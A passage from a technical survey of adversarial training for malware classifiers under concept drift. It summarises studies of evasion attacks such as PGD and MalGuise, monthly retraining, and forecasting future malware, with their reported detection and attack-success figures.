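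Kozák, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* that earlier hardening methods caused regressions when a hardened model replaced an ordinary one. Their alternative, EXE-scanner, keeps the existing detector and adds a second model trained to recognise adversarial files. They report robustness similar to that of hardened models, without the regressions.

If the second model examines only files that the first has passed as benign, it can add detections but can't cancel any. It can also add false alarms. If the first model flags 0.1% of benign files and the second flags another 0.1% of the rest, the combined false-alarm rate is almost 0.2%. A developer who must stay below 0.1% would need to raise at least one threshold, and the system could then miss malware that the original detector had caught.

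## Adversarial training as malware changes over time

A malware classifier's detection rate falls over time even without gradient-based attacks. Malware authors create new families, copy techniques from one another and rewrite code that antivirus products have started to flag. Benign software and operating systems change too. Researchers call this concept drift. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and edit them until no product detects them.

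### Testing on newer files

A random split of training and test files hides this loss, because variants of the same malware family end up on both sides. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such tests had inflated many published results. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) gives three rules for a fairer test. Every training file must be older than every test file, the malware and benign files in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

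They applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, Drebin's linear model had an F1 score of 0.85, and DeepDrebin, the neural network of Grosse and colleagues, had 0.84. When the models were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, their average F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.49. The linear model's score fell mostly because it missed malware, with an average recall of 0.39 and an average precision of 0.75.

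These averages use a measure called area under time (AUT). If P(k) is the classifier's score in test period *k* and there are *N* periods, then:

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. A perfect classifier has an AUT of 1.

Scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would also give an AUT of 0.7, so a single value does not show whether a classifier is getting worse. Kan and colleagues therefore also compute AUT over shorter windows. Drebin's linear model scored 0.75 in the first three months of testing and 0.14 in the last three.

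### What could happen to robustness

If a developer adversarially trains a classifier on January's malware, does the classifier still resist the same attack when the attacker starts from February's malware? If the developer then retrains it on February's files, does it keep its robustness?

New malware may lie closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change is enough to evade detection. Retraining on unaltered files does nothing to maintain the model's robustness, because those files do not include the attacks it was trained to resist. Updates can also reduce robustness. In experiments on image classifiers, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that adversarial examples that failed against the old model could succeed against the new one.

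### Monthly retraining with and without attacked files

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested Android detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month until the end of 2024, using labels for the 400 new apps it classified with the least confidence. They measured results over the last 30 months.

Their strongest attack was the greedy code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, with up to 100 pieces of benign code per app. They calculated its effect on the features without building the apps. In one test, the detectors retrained only on unaltered apps. In another, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered versions replaced the originals in retraining. The table shows attack success rates for five of the detectors:

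| Detector | Retrained on unaltered apps | Retrained on attacked malware |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% |
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% |

The first results column is an AUT and the second pools all 30 months, so small differences between them mean little. Retraining on unaltered apps left four of these detectors with no protection from the attack. Retraining on attacked malware helped some neural networks a great deal but did not help Drebin's linear model. DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, recovered the most, but its F1 score was still 32.3%, compared with 43.6% without an attack.

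Most of these detectors had little robustness to begin with, so the first test does not show that retraining removes it. RAMDA, which was designed to resist evasion, kept part of its resistance through 30 months of ordinary updates.

Herzog and colleagues also built a detector, MalSets, that needs no attacked files because adding features can never lower a file's score. It converts each feature separately into numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and combines these values using non-negative weights. Every monthly update must obey the same constraint, so retraining cannot remove the protection. None of the attacks evaded MalSets, but they could only add features. The constraint reduced the detector's F1 score from 48.1% to 38.4%.

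### A detector designed for drift

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied adversarial training on a Windows detector called AdvDA. AdvDA reads each file as an image and uses a neural network to extract 512 features. It trains on many older files and a few recent ones, and tries to make the two groups look alike in those features. Its objective is:

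minimise L(older files) + 0.5 · L(recent files) + 0.02 · Ω

Here L is the classification loss, and Ω is high when a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish older files from recent ones. The "adversarial" in AdvDA (adversarial domain adaptation) refers to training against this discriminator, not to evasion.

The older malware came from March to May 2024, which supplied about 3,000 training samples. For each update, the researchers added 500 randomly chosen malicious and benign files from one month and tested the detector on the next month's files. They did this five times, from July to December. In each of these months, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data.

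They used two attacks:

- **PGD** had full access to the model and could change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The test attack took 20 steps and the training attack took five.
- **MalGuise** saw only the detector's score. It reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that has no effect on what the program does, and searches for the changes that lower the score most. The file could grow by at most 5%.

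All five defences started from a trained AdvDA model and continued training it on attacked versions of the recent files. They differed in how they treated the older files:

- **DART (clean)** used PGD on the recent files and left the older ones unaltered.
- **DART (adv)** also used PGD on the older files, to raise their classification loss.
- **DART (kl)** used PGD on the older files to move the model's predictions as far as possible from those for the unaltered versions.
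- **MalGuise (clean)** replaced recent malware with versions that had evaded the undefended detector.
- **MalGuise (adv)** did the same for older malware as well.

The DART defences use adversarial training, while the MalGuise defences use adversarial retraining on a fixed batch. The researchers trained each DART defence with both PGD budgets, which gave nine models for each month, including the undefended detector.

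### Which defence held against which attack

Comparing attack success rates can be unfair when the models detect different malware before the attack. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malware that all nine models detected, with each model's threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1% or 2%. The table averages the results over the three rates and five months. Clean detection covers all the unaltered test malware, and the hours are for one monthly update.

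| Model (PGD training budget) | Success of PGD, budget 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Clean detection | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| DART (clean), 2/255 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 2/255 | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| DART (clean), 8/255 | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
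| DART (kl), 8/255 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise (clean) | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise (adv) | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

PGD training protected the detector against PGD on the next month's malware, provided that the training budget was at least as large as the attacker's. When both budgets were 2/255, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time against DART (adv) and 3.7% against DART (kl), compared with 100% against the undefended detector. Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker's budget rose to 8/255. Training with a budget of 8/255 restored it but lowered clean detection by 10 to 13 percentage points.

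The results also depended on the false positive rate. Against DART (clean) trained at 2/255, PGD with the same budget succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Allowing more false positives lowers the detection threshold, so the attack has to push the score down further. Averages over the three rates therefore understate the risk for a developer who needs very few false alarms.

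Neither type of defence protected against the other attack. PGD evaded both MalGuise defences every time, and MalGuise evaded the DART models about as often as the undefended one. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD altering every pixel slightly, while MalGuise alters a few parts of the program. They suggest running a model of each kind and flagging a file if either model detects malware, though this could add false alarms.

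Attacking the older files was essential to defending against PGD. DART (clean) left those files unaltered, and PGD succeeded against it 28.6% of the time at the smaller budget, about nine times as often as against DART (adv). For MalGuise, attacking the older malware gained less than two percentage points, cut clean detection by more than half, and took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours.

The MalGuise results are more relevant to real attackers, because only MalGuise is designed to produce working programs. However, MalGuise was already a weak attack on this detector, although it had evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time on the same kind of test. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to AdvDA's image network and its adaptation to drift, but the comparison with MalConv doesn't show how much each contributed.

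The malware that all nine models detected was also probably easier to detect than average. MalGuise (adv) missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware, so this shared set left out most of the difficult samples. The set contained 54 to 541 files, depending on the month and threshold.

The study shows that a newly hardened model can keep much of its robustness for a month. The researchers did not report attacks on malware from the training month, so the study does not show how much robustness the model loses in that time. They also hardened the detector again at every update, whereas a test of whether updates wash out robustness would harden a model once and then update it on unaltered files. They could not measure drift in benign software because their benign files had no dates.

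### Adversarial examples as predictions

Adversarial training might also help with drift itself. If malware authors change their files to avoid detection, attacks on a current classifier might produce examples that resemble future malware. Training on those examples would then prepare the classifier to detect that malware.

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, tested this idea, mostly at the antivirus company Avast. They had reason for optimism because earlier spam filters trained with an adversary in mind had lost less accuracy over time than ordinary ones. Developers can also deal with drift by retraining regularly, so the researchers compared every method with an ordinary model retrained for each test period.

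They used the EMBER features of Windows files from two collections. On the public EMBER dataset from 2018, they trained on three months of files and tested on the next month. On 3.7 million files that Avast received between July and December 2019, they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. Without retraining, the oldest models trained on Avast files detected only 60% to 75% of malware in some October weeks, while more recent models detected over 95%.

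FGSM and PGD training made the classifier more robust to artificial examples but barely changed its detection of future malware. On EMBER, FGSM training raised detection by 1.2 percentage points in March and April at a low false positive rate, but lowered it slightly at higher rates. PGD training was slightly worse than ordinary training on both collections. The PGD in this study multiplied the raw gradient by a constant instead of using its sign, and the researchers think its steps were probably too small. Larger steps made detection of future malware worse.

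These effects may be small because little had changed between training and testing. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on the 21 malware families in each collection whose features had changed the most, using only 100 features. They also trained an "upper bound" model with real malware from the test period, which no developer could have in advance.

This experiment added a third source of predictions, a generative network called a CycleGAN. The network learned how each family's feature vectors had changed from one period to the next, then applied similar changes to current malware. A second network was trained to convert the results back, which made the first less likely to produce the same output for every file.

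The table gives the average change in detection compared with ordinary retraining, in percentage points, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Added to the training data | EMBER | Avast |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM examples | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| CycleGAN predictions | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real future malware | +5.9 | +7.0 |

The CycleGAN achieved about a fifth of the possible gain on EMBER and nearly half on the Avast data, while FGSM achieved almost none. The CycleGAN's predictions raised detection by 13 points in one week of the Avast data, but they tripled the false positive rate in the last test week. The researchers chose the 21 families by comparing training files with test files, so a developer could not have made the same selection beforehand.

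### Why gradients may be poor forecasts

Adversarial examples exploit the weaknesses of one model and may not resemble the malware that attackers later choose to write. Bošanský and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training may therefore harden a classifier against files that never appear.

An add-only gradient attack on the four-feature classifier always chooses the third and fourth features. A malware author who does not know the weights might instead add a new way of stealing passwords, and its code could involve features that are not among the model's inputs. A gradient attack cannot choose those features. New features are common in practice. In the Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues studied, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year.

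The objection is weaker for changes that malware authors make to evade detection. If several antivirus products share a weakness, both a gradient attack and a malware author testing drafts on a public scanner might find it. *REPLICANT*, whose attacks add real code to apps, reported a mild gain under drift. FGSM changes every EMBER feature at once, which few real malware updates would do. Despite FGSM's poor results, realistic attacks might therefore give better predictions, but Bošanský and colleagues did not test them.
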